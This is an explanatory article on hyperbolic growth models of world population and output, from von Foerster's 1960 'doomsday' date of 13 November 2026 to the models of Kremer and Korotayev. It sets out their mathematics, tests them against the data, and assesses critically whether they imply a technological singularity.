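# Hyperbolic growth models of history and the claim that they point to a technological singularity around 2025 to 2030

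## What is hyperbolic growth, and what does "singularity" mean in these models?

Hyperbolic growth models of history are equations that researchers fit to very long records, such as estimates of world population since antiquity. In these equations, growth speeds up so sharply that the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, called the singularity date, t*. Several of the best-known fits put t* between 2026 and 2029. These dates are the basis for the claim that a technological singularity will occur around then. In this claim, "singularity" means a period of extremely fast technological change, usually driven by self-improving machines.

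Much of the argument belongs to big history, the study of "the integrated history of the Cosmos, Earth, Life, and Humanity" (International Big History Association, quoted in Korotayev and LePoire, *The Singularity in Big History*). The central paper is Korotayev (2018), *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, which compares the singularity dates from three series. The first is world population, with a date of 2027, rounded from the 13 November 2026 given in a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Larry Amiot. The other two are milestone lists, which date major transitions from the origin of the galaxy or of life to the present, and they gave 2027 and 2029. The November 2026 date has passed without world population becoming infinite, but Korotayev (2025), *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, puts forward the same analysis again.

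Such different records agree to within two years, which looks striking. How much this agreement can mean depends partly on the kind of curve involved.

### From steady growth to hyperbolic growth

Let N be the size of something, say the number of people alive, and let dN/dt be the amount that N gains per year. In linear growth the gain is constant, as in a town that adds 1,000 people every year. In exponential growth the gain is proportional to size, dN/dt = aN, so the percentage rate never changes; money at a fixed compound interest rate behaves this way. In hyperbolic growth the gain is proportional to the square of size:

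dN/dt = aN²

Here the percentage rate is aN, and it rises as N rises. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, has a handy comparison. If a population grows tenfold, its yearly gain also grows tenfold under exponential growth, but a hundredfold under hyperbolic growth. (Any growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time counts as superexponential. Hyperbolic growth is one kind.)

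The equation is easier to solve than it looks. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, goes through the reciprocal, 1/N, and the steps are these:

1. Divide both sides by N², which gives (1/N²) dN/dt = a.
2. The left side is the rate at which −1/N changes. So 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year.
3. If the size is N₀ in year t₀, then 1/N = 1/N₀ − a(t − t₀).
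4. Anything that falls at a constant speed reaches zero eventually. This one does so at t* = t₀ + 1/(aN₀), and therefore 1/N = a(t* − t).
5. Turn both sides upside down and write C for 1/a:

N = C/(t* − t)

As t approaches t*, the divisor approaches zero and N grows without limit. An exponential curve also becomes enormous, but its value is finite on every date.

In this solution, N doubles each time the time left until t* halves. If 100 years remain, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years, because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100.

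In Korotayev's version of the population curve, C = 215 billion person-years and t* = 2027. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the formula gives a population of 215/67, or about 3.2 billion. The population would then double in half that time, 33.5 years, reaching 6.4 billion in mid-1993. It would reach 12.8 billion in 2010 and 25.7 billion in 2018, and doublings just before 2027 would take days and then seconds.

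That is plainly absurd as a forecast, but the curve fits past population fairly well. A teaching module published by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has a table of population estimates, including 200 million for the year 1000, 728 million for 1750, 1,608 million for 1900 and 3,005 million for 1960. For the same years the formula gives 209, 776, 1,693 and 3,209 million, all within 7 percent of the estimates (though the earliest estimates are educated guesses). The table also shows the doubling times shrinking. Population roughly doubled in the 200 years from 1650 to 1850, again in the 90 years to 1940, and again in the 40 years to 1980.

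### Why any feedback above zero produces a date

The square in the equation is a special case. A more general form is

dN/dt = aN^(1+b)

where b measures how strongly size feeds back on the percentage growth rate. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, solve it in the same way, by collecting the N terms on one side and integrating. In the notation used here the answer is

N = 1/[ab(t* − t)]^(1/b)

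For any b above zero there is a finite t*, because each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. That ratio is below 1 even if b is only slightly positive, so infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time. At b = 0 the equation becomes the exponential one and every doubling takes equally long, so there is no finite t*.

| Growth | b | Equation | Solution | Each doubling takes | Singularity date |
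|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | dN/dt = a | N = N₀ + at | twice as long as the last | none |
| Exponential | 0 | dN/dt = aN | N = N₀e^(at) | as long as the last | none |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | dN/dt = aN² | N = C/(t* − t) | half as long as the last | t* |

However, a model can imply a singularity without implying that it is near. The time left until t* is 1/(b × g), where g is the current growth rate. If g is 1.5 percent a year, about what the population curve implies for 1960, the singularity is 67 years away with b = 1 and nearly 670 years away with b = 0.1, although the two curves would look much the same over a decade or two. Because historical data are noisy, it can also be hard to tell a small positive b, which implies a singularity, from b = 0, which does not.

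The date of the singularity depends on the starting value of the population as well as on the equation, so Johansen and Sornette call the singularity "movable" in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. A researcher who fits the curve must therefore estimate the date, t*, from the data, along with the other parameters.

Fits to real data do not always give b = 1. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, writes the curve as a/(D − t)^M, where D is the singularity date and M is 1/b. A pure hyperbola has M = 1, and exponential growth is the limit as M goes to infinity. The 1960 population paper had M = 0.99, very nearly a pure hyperbola, while Taagepera's fit to the years 400 to 1900 has M = 0.70, so b is about 1.43. Both curves are superexponential, but neither is strictly a hyperbola, and Taagepera calls them "quasi-hyperbolic".

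### Reading the graphs, and what R² measures

On ordinary axes, a hyperbola stays almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, complains that this shape misleads readers into looking for an event that separated the slow part from the fast part, when one unchanging formula produces both. An exponential curve looks much the same, so the two are hard to tell apart on ordinary axes.

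A semi-logarithmic graph makes it easier to tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100), while its time axis is ordinary. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and hyperbolic growth still curves upwards. Korotayev uses this test against Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea of a singularity. Kurzweil calls the acceleration in his milestone graphs exponential, but the points curve upwards on semi-logarithmic axes, and exponential growth has no singularity date.

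On a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, a hyperbola becomes a straight line if the horizontal axis shows the years left until t*. Every tenfold drop in the time remaining goes with a tenfold rise in N. But one has to choose t* before drawing the graph. Yakovenko considers the method suitable for finding the exponent but a problem for finding the date, and plots 1/N against ordinary time instead. A hyperbola then becomes a falling straight line, and t* is the year the line reaches zero. For population data from 1700 to 2000, that year is 2030.

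Another check, which doesn't require t*, is to compare the growth rate directly with the population size. Smith and Moore's module does this on a log-log plot, where the slope of the line is 1 + b. Smith and Moore explain that one can estimate the growth in a given year from the data points on either side of it. In the MAA table, this gives growth of 4.4 million people a year around 1800 and 56.5 million around 1960, a 12.8-fold increase, while the population grew 3.3-fold. Exponential growth would have made the yearly gain 3.3 times larger, and hyperbolic growth 11 times larger. Two points are a weak test, but they clearly favor faster-than-exponential growth.

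Papers in this field usually report the quality of a fit as R², which equals 1 minus a fraction. The top of the fraction is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve, and the bottom is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and their average. A perfect fit scores 1. The standard way to choose the curve's constants, the method of least squares, makes the top of the fraction as small as possible. Korotayev reports R² = 0.996 for the population curve between 1000 and 1970, meaning the curve accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in the estimates.

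A near-perfect R² doesn't prove that the formula is right. R² compares the curve with a flat line through the average, which fits badly when the data rise more than tenfold, so any curve that rises in roughly the same way as the data will score well. R² also covers only the years used in the fit, which end in 1970. For 2000, the formula gives 8.0 billion people, whereas the mean of the estimates that Taagepera collected is 6.0 billion.

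### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a point where a formula stops producing a usable value. At t* the hyperbola asks for C divided by zero, which has no answer, and after t* it gives a negative number of people. The trouble lies in the formula, and a couple of recent papers show how it gets there. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a model in which productivity per head rises exponentially with population, using an approximation that holds only while the feedback is small. Near t* the feedback is no longer small, so the approximation breaks down just where the curve gets dramatic. (This does not make the model any tamer. Without the approximation it would blow up sooner.)

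*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points to a different weakness: the smooth equation diverges at a finite date, but the step-by-step version of the same model does not. In the population example, starting with 3.2 billion people in 1960 and applying the hyperbolic rule once a year instead of continuously gives a total of about 70 billion in 2027. That total is absurdly large but still finite, because a finite number of finite additions cannot add up to infinity.

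"Singularity" can also mean the end of a growth regime. Panov, LePoire and colleagues argue in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* that the mode of evolution has to change near the singular point, t*, because that point cannot be reached. On this reading, if the fit is right, the old pattern must end by t* and may well end earlier. The mathematics does not determine what comes next. Yakovenko replaces the infinite spike with a population peak of about 8.2 billion in 2030. Korotayev treats t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change begins to slow.

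The technological singularity is a separate idea, about what machines will be able to do. Korotayev and LePoire trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Kurzweil's book dates it to 2045. Panov and colleagues connect the question of what lies beyond t* with strong AI, by which they mean a system that surpasses human intelligence in every respect and can develop itself further. A technological singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite, and it could happen while world population was falling. Inferring one from a fitted t* requires showing that the curve tracks technological capability and that the acceleration continues until very close to that date. Korotayev, whose calculations supply the matching dates, rejects that inference and sees no reason to expect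 technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029.

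## How did population data yield the date 13 November 2026, and what happened instead?

The date comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short article in the 4 November 1960 issue of *Science*. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two students fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity late in 2026. They stated in the subtitle that the date held only if population kept growing as it had over the previous two millennia.

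### From communication to a formula

The argument starts from a quantity called productivity, a, which is births per person per year minus deaths per person per year. If a never changes, the population grows exponentially.

Biologists usually expect *a* to fall as a population becomes crowded, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If *a* falls in proportion to the number of animals, the population follows the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that this curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

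They thought people were different because people can communicate and so form coalitions. Animals that can't communicate well play something close to a zero-sum game against each other, in which one animal's gain is another's loss. If the links between people become strong enough, the whole population behaves like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger population can then form a better coalition, which reduces the hazards of the environment and raises living standards, so a should rise with N. They mentioned the growth of cities and of mass communication as support, but measured neither.

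They wrote the idea as

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. Putting this into dN/dt = aN gives the feedback equation of the previous section, with b = 1/k and a₀ as its constant. The solution is therefore

N = K/(t* − t)^k

where K stands for (k/a₀)^k.

The authors called t* "doomsday" and the time left until t* the "dooms-time". The growth rate at any moment is k divided by the dooms-time, so it goes to infinity along with the population.

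### Fitting the curve

The authors found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, from the time of Christ to 1958. Many came from ordinary reference books, such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*, and others from League of Nations and United Nations publications. The authors dropped any estimate they suspected was copied from another, and they left 1958 out of the calculations. They used world totals rather than regional ones so that migration and local ups and downs would largely cancel out.

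The method of least squares then gave them three numbers:

- t* = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The fitted formula is therefore

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

At the start of 1960, for instance, 66.87 years remained until 13 November 2026. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is about 2.8 billion people. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates (the root mean square deviation) was about 7 percent over the whole record.

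The value of k is surprising because the authors had proposed that productivity was a "weak function" of population, and k = 0.99 means almost full proportionality, as in a pure hyperbola. The fitting procedure didn't force k to be so close to 1. But the fit can't show that communication was the cause, since any other process that made the growth rate proportional to population would have produced the same curve.

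(The paper also contains what looks like an arithmetical slip. It gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the years remaining, but its own equation gives 0.503, in line with the rule that each doubling takes half the time left.)

Korotayev's version of the curve, used in the previous section, has almost the same singularity date but gives higher population totals for the twentieth century. Whether population later exceeded the forecast or fell below it therefore depends on the curve.

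### How exact was the date?

The year came out of the fit, but the choice of day was showmanship. To two decimal places, 2026.87 covers every day from 12 to 16 November 2026, and the authors picked Friday the 13th. That day was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to RMF24's *Koniec świata w piątek 13 listopada 2026 roku?*. He had once been a stage magician, and The News' *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports that the historian Alan MacEachern suggests the paper was a kind of trick, with rigorous science inside an absurd, attention-grabbing package.

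Even the year was uncertain by plus or minus 5.5 years, a range from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032. The authors wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about 10 years, which they considered a great improvement on what earlier generations could have managed. They wrote that Charlemagne could have found the date to within 300 years using the population evidence of his own day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They called the calculations behind these figures simple but didn't print them.

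The margin covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve and assumes that the same formula will hold until doomsday. The paper treats this assumption too lightly, arguing that it requires extrapolating only 4 percent beyond the last data point. That is roughly right in calendar years, but calendar years are a poor measure of how much the extrapolation assumes. Under the formula, the population doubles a little less than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

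"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges that the formula also fails for the distant past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is at least imaginable, but the population doesn't fall to a single person until about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. The paper explains that the assumption of communication between people loses its meaning that far back. It doesn't examine whether a similar limit applies to the future.

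### What the authors wanted

In 1960 people were arguing about population control. Those the paper calls optimists believed that food production would keep up with any population, while the pessimists expected resources to run out. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food. The population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that technology would remain adequate for at least three more generations. Even so, they warned that our great-great-grandchildren, though they would not starve, "will be squeezed to death".

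The formula gives a population of about 62 trillion on the day before doomsday. The authors put the earth's land area at 52.7 million square miles, which would leave each person about 2.2 square meters.

It is hard to read this as a sincere forecast, and the end of the paper makes it clear that the authors wanted to prevent such growth. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady much as a thermostat holds a temperature. The level mattered less to them than keeping it constant. To do that, births have to equal deaths, and because nobody wanted to shorten lives, the births had to give way. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or the average family to slightly more than two children. The authors listed some measures that people had already suggested, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and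 the removal of tax deductions. (They also mentioned space travel, provided that the travelers got no permit to come back.)

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect infinite numbers of people and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. It also presented the tax on larger families as his own proposal, and added that he was the father of three. Other coverage dropped the condition in the subtitle, as in Science News' headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). For years afterward, people treated the equation as a serious authority. According to RMF24, it appeared in textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography, in American court arguments about abortion, and in the Canadian parliament, where someone cited it in favor of pesticides.

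### The objections in Science

*Science* printed letters about the paper in two batches in 1961, and von Foerster, Mora and Amiot answered. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists another reply from April 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The dispute was partly about what drives population growth and partly about which ways of treating the data were acceptable. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, whereas the natural scientists added people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources.

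Some researchers called the conclusions absurd, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers criticized the model for ignoring practical limits on how fast a human population can grow.

This complaint is right because productivity, as the paper defines it, is births minus deaths. A falling death rate can raise it only until nobody dies, and any further acceleration has to come from births. At the start of 2020 the formula requires growth of 14.4 percent a year. If nobody died and a quarter of the population were women of childbearing age, each of these women would need to have a baby every 21 months. By the start of 2024 the required growth is 34.5 percent a year, and each would need to have about 1.4 babies a year, which is impossible unless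 many of the births are twins.

So biology alone guaranteed that the population would leave the curve before 2026, whatever happened to food, technology or government. This doesn't contradict the paper's claim about what would follow if the old pattern continued, but it means the pattern could never have continued all the way to t*. The objection doesn't establish when the population would leave the curve, and for a while it didn't seem to be doing so.

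### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

In July 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" answered much the same question in the same journal in September 1987. The figures available for those years support Umpleby. IBTimes UK notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the doomsday equation came closer to the real population totals than many demographic projections did.

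The table compares the original formula with the record. All figures are for the start of the year or close to it.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | about 5.2 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | about 6.9 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 96 | just over 8 | 53% |

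The 1960 figure is the estimate in the MAA table, and the 2000 figure is the mean of the estimates that Taagepera collected. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) gives that day as 11 July 1987 and puts the population 13 years earlier at 4 billion. Moffett (1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion in the summer of 1994. The figures for 1990, 2010 and 2025 are interpolated between these totals and the 8.3 billion of November 2026, so they are approximate, but by 2010 the gap is much too large for the imprecision to matter.

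The first three rows support the formula less than they seem to. In 1975 the population was about 11 percent above the curve, which is more than the typical 7 percent gap in the original fit. By 1990 it was only about 4 percent above, because it was growing more slowly than the formula required, and it was about to fall below the curve.

The departure from the formula shows up much earlier in the growth rates than in the totals. World population grew by an average of about 2 percent a year as it rose from 3 billion in 1960 to 4 billion in 1974, faster than the formula required. Growth then averaged only about 1.7 percent a year until the population reached 5 billion in 1987, while the formula's rate rose from 1.9 to 2.5 percent. By the first half of the 1990s, actual growth had fallen to about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half of what the formula required.

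The growth rate peaked even earlier, in the early 1960s, according to Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities. UA.News relays his remarks, which he made to *Popular Science*. The model's central rule, that growth speeds up as the population gets larger, therefore stopped holding within a few years of the paper's publication. Anyone who checked only the population totals would have missed this for about three decades, because the population started ahead of the model's curve and pulled further ahead during the 1960s, and slower growth took that long to use up the lead.

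In an article in *The Conversation*, reported in IBTimes UK's *'End of the World' Is 12 Days Away, According to 1960 Study* (2026), MacEachern says that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. The figures above agree with this fairly well. The formula gives 4.7 billion people in July 1987, against a recorded 5.0 billion, and 5.7 billion in the summer of 1994, against 5.6 billion, so the lines cross in the early 1990s. Other sources place the crossing later. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point between the paper and its doomsday, and Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure at around 2000. The exact year matters little, because near the crossing the two curves differ by only a percent or two, less than the uncertainty in many population estimates.

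The choice of curve matters more. By Korotayev's version, population was never ahead of schedule in these years. That version gives 3.2 billion for 1960, 4.1 billion for 1975 and 5.8 billion for 1990, all above the recorded populations. Umpleby's claim that population was "ahead of schedule" was true of the 1960 formula, partly because that formula's figure was already about 7 percent too low in the year it appeared.

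In 1990 Umpleby wrote about the dispute in "The Scientific Revolution in Demography", shortly before the population totals dropped below the curve. Two decades later Willms added the data from 1960 onwards to the original estimates and found that the combined data no longer supported the model. He replaced it with equations in which population accelerates at first and then levels off at a maximum, which removes the singularity. His equations resemble the S-shaped curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had rejected for human beings, although they need more adjustable constants.

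### Why growth slowed

Birth rates fell for several reasons. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations: family planning, more education for women, better access to contraception, the move to cities (where children cost more to raise), and lower child mortality, which let parents have fewer children and still be confident that some would grow up. Some of the decline was forced. RMF24 mentions compulsory sterilizations in South Asia and China's one-child policy, which lasted until 2015.

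As child mortality fell, parents eventually responded by having fewer children, which the formula does not account for. In the formula, fewer deaths mean higher productivity and faster growth. Later authors treat the resulting slowdown, the demographic transition, as a turning point in a much longer history, but it made the 1960 forecast fail.

The authors wanted the birth rate cut to about half its 1960 level, and according to IBTimes UK it is now slightly less than half. They expected a cut of that size to stop population growth. It hasn't yet, because their calculation used the 1960 death rate and people have been living longer since then.

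### When the date passed

On Friday 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace. They discussed nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance and superintelligent computers, and whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it.

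Some news coverage got the mathematics wrong. UA.News, for example, described the model as exponential, but an exponential curve would never have produced a doomsday. Exponential growth at 2 percent a year, the rate in the 1960s and early 1970s, would have turned the 4 billion people of 1974 into about 11 billion by November 2026. That is too high, but it is the right order of magnitude, whereas the hyperbola had already reached 96 billion at the start of 2025.

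The United Nations now projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to Interia's report on the UN's *World Population Prospects*. That projection depends on assumptions about births many decades ahead. Yakovenko's refit of the hyperbola instead had the population peaking at about 8.2 billion in 2030, a level the world has already passed. The number of children under 15 peaked in 2021, according to RMF24, so all net growth since then has come from people aged 15 and over.

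## Why would population and technology grow hyperbolically at all?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot attributed the acceleration to people's ability to form coalitions. Most later explanations rely on inventions instead. More people come up with more ideas, better technology allows the same land to feed more people, and the larger population comes up with ideas even faster.

The feedback loop between population and technology depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A plow can work only one field at a time, but every farmer who hears of the design can build one, and inventing it takes the same effort however many people use it. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population ten times as large produces ten times as many inventions, and everyone in it can use all of them.

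Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, works through an example in which population rises from 10 million to 100 million. Technology must have improved about tenfold to support ten times as many people. There are also ten times as many potential inventors, so technology improves at ten times the percentage rate. Because that rate applies to a level of technology ten times as high, the absolute improvement is 100 times as large. If population keeps up with what technology can support, its yearly gain also rises a hundredfold, as the N² rule predicts.

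### From land and labor to N²

The standard formal version comes from an economist, Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with an equation for what an economy produces:

Y = T N^α L^(1−α)

Y is total output, T the level of technology, N the population and L the amount of land. The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to extra workers. The amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets L to 1 and it drops out. Dividing by N then gives income per person:

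y = T N^(α−1)

Since α is below 1, the exponent is negative. With technology fixed, every extra person makes everybody slightly poorer, because more people have to live off the same land.

The next assumption goes back to Thomas Malthus. There is some level of income, ȳ, at which population holds steady. Above it population grows, and below it population shrinks. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, give the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory as follows: before industrialization, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to more people who were not much richer. Kremer's simple model makes this happen instantly, so that income always equals ȳ. Putting ȳ in place of y and solving for N gives

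N = (T/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population now depends on technology alone. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of 1 − α, which is the share of output that goes to landowners. With that value, a doubling of technology supports 2³, or eight, times as many people. In terms of growth rates (take logarithms and differentiate), the equation becomes

growth rate of N = growth rate of T/(1−α)

What remains is to say how fast technology improves. If each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are, then

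growth rate of T = gN

where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous line, and multiplying both sides by N, gives

dN/dt = [g/(1−α)] N²

This is the hyperbolic equation, with a = g/(1−α). In the 1960 paper, a was just a number to fit, but here it is larger when people are more inventive and smaller when land matters more to production.

### Growth rates over a million years

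If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population size, the same assumptions about land and income would give exponential growth, and the population's growth rate would not depend on its size. Kremer tested whether it does. He used estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which for most of that span are inferred from archaeology. He calculated the average growth rate in each of 37 intervals and compared it with the population at the start of the interval.

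A straight line fits these points well. Growth in percent per year is about 0.524 times the population in billions, with R² = 0.92, and the line passes almost exactly through zero, as the equation requires. When Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, R² fell to 0.62 but the slope barely changed. Simple averages also show the acceleration. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600.

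With a slope of 0.524 and the 3.02 billion people in Kremer's table for 1960, the singularity comes 63 years later, in 2023. That is close to the date in the 1960 paper, as expected, since both estimates use much the same population history.

The correlation is consistent with the story about inventors but doesn't prove it. Kremer concedes that an exponential function of the calendar year, with a suitable constant, can replace population in the regression. Disasters can also hide the relationship for a century or more. China's population fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, after the Mongol conquests, and the Black Death then killed a third of Europe's population. The model describes the long-run trend that remains after such shocks average out.

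### Five regions and the rising sea

A better test would compare several separate worlds that started alike but had different numbers of people. Prehistory has something close to this. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. After that, ideas could hardly pass between them. Kremer assumes that all five regions began with similar technology and the same population density. The region with the most land would then have had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

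In 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked several tools used on the Australian mainland, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

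| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

(The area of Flinders Island follows Kremer's text. His own table has ten times as much, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

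Kremer reasons that if population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of being ranked by technology in the same order as by size, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But those odds assume that nothing else about a large landmass helps technology, which is doubtful. A continent, for example, has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate than an island. The same order could therefore appear even if the number of inventors made no difference, and five cases are too few to tell the explanations apart.

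Tasmania may be the most informative of them, because its people once made bone tools and then lost the ability. This suggests that a small population can struggle even to keep the knowledge it has. But this loss doesn't fit the simple equation, in which technology grows at the rate gN and so can never decline. Kremer notes that one could add a rate of technological decay, but regards this as relevant only to particular cases like Flinders Island.

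The densities are a harder test than the ranking, and the model does less well on them. It gets Australia and Tasmania about right but gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. Matching the Old World's density in 1500 requires a = 0.0335 per billion people, more than six times the value from the long-run regression. With that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573.

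Korotayev's 2005 macromodel has a similar mismatch. It uses the same feedback loop but lets population gradually approach the limit set by technology. In the same units, its constant is 0.032 for 10,000 to 500 BC and 0.0041 for 500 BC to 1962. Taken literally, this means people before 500 BC were nearly eight times as inventive as their descendants, although they had far fewer ways to share ideas. The mismatch may come partly from the starting population of about 4 million in 10,000 BC. Kremer calculates that starting with 10 million, a figure some researchers prefer, and treating the whole world as a single unit would give a constant of only 0.0085 up to 1500.

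Treating the whole world as a single unit is a strong assumption. Korotayev imagines a world population that grows fourfold but is split into four groups that never meet. Together they produce four times as many inventions, but each group can use only its own, so technology doesn't improve any faster for anyone. The world curve can be hyperbolic only if most people share in most inventions. Korotayev argues that they did. Ironworking spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries, and by the first century AD more than 90 percent of all people lived in the connected belt of societies across Eurasia and around the Mediterranean. Taagepera adds that inventions could spread slowly, as long as they took much less time than the population took to double. After the year 400, doubling took about 1,000 years.

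### When income rises too

In Kremer's simple model, living standards never rise, which is a reasonable approximation for most of history. According to Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, the average standard of living seems to have risen very little for thousands of years, then rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

But income can't have stayed exactly at subsistence, because in a Malthusian world population grows only when income is above that level. Kremer addresses this in a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond. Population therefore stays below the level that technology could support at subsistence income. The faster technology improves, the wider this gap becomes and the higher income rises.

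Korotayev, with his colleagues Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, built a model around this gap. They call it the surplus, S: income per person minus m, the income at which population would hold steady. The version in Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, has two equations for growth and one for world output, G:

dN/dt = k₁SN

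dS/dt = k₂NS

G = mN + SN

According to the first equation, population grows faster when the surplus per person is larger, mainly because better-fed people live longer. According to the second, the surplus grows faster when there are more people, because more people means more inventors. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dS/dN = k₂/k₁, which is constant, so the surplus rises linearly with population. In the data up to 1950, each additional million people went with roughly one extra dollar of surplus per person.

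Once the surplus has grown well beyond its starting value, it is therefore roughly proportional to population, S = (k₂/k₁)N. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = k₂N², the hyperbola again. The part of output above subsistence, SN, is proportional to N². Since N = C/(t* − t), world output should come to follow the square of a hyperbola (with a new constant C):

G = C/(t* − t)²

Korotayev calls this a quadratic hyperbola. Each time the years left until t* halve, population doubles and output quadruples.

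Korotayev and Malkov fitted this curve to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1973. The best fit has t* = 2005.56, and they note that von Foerster and colleagues could have used it to announce an "economic doomsday" on 23 July 2005. As the model requires, the curve fits output better than a simple hyperbola does (R² of 0.9986 against 0.9956), and the simple hyperbola fits population better (0.9991 against 0.9963). The differences are tiny, however.

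Another reason not to rely on these fits is that the model requires population and output to share one singularity date, but the fits to Maddison's data give 2014 for population and 2005 for output. Leaving the subsistence term, mN, out of the fitted curve doesn't explain the gap. That term grows as a simple hyperbola, and fitting a quadratic curve to simple hyperbolic growth makes the date later (for population it moves from 2014 to 2065), whereas the date for output is too early.

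The surplus in ancient times is also very uncertain. Maddison puts average income in the year 1 at $444 in 1990 prices. Korotayev and Malkov set m, the income needed to keep population steady, at $440, which leaves a surplus of about $4. Maddison's subsistence figure of $400 would leave $44, about ten times as much. Korotayev and Malkov justify their higher value by arguing that keeping population steady required roads, law and armies as well as food. That is reasonable, but nobody knows average income or m to within a few dollars.

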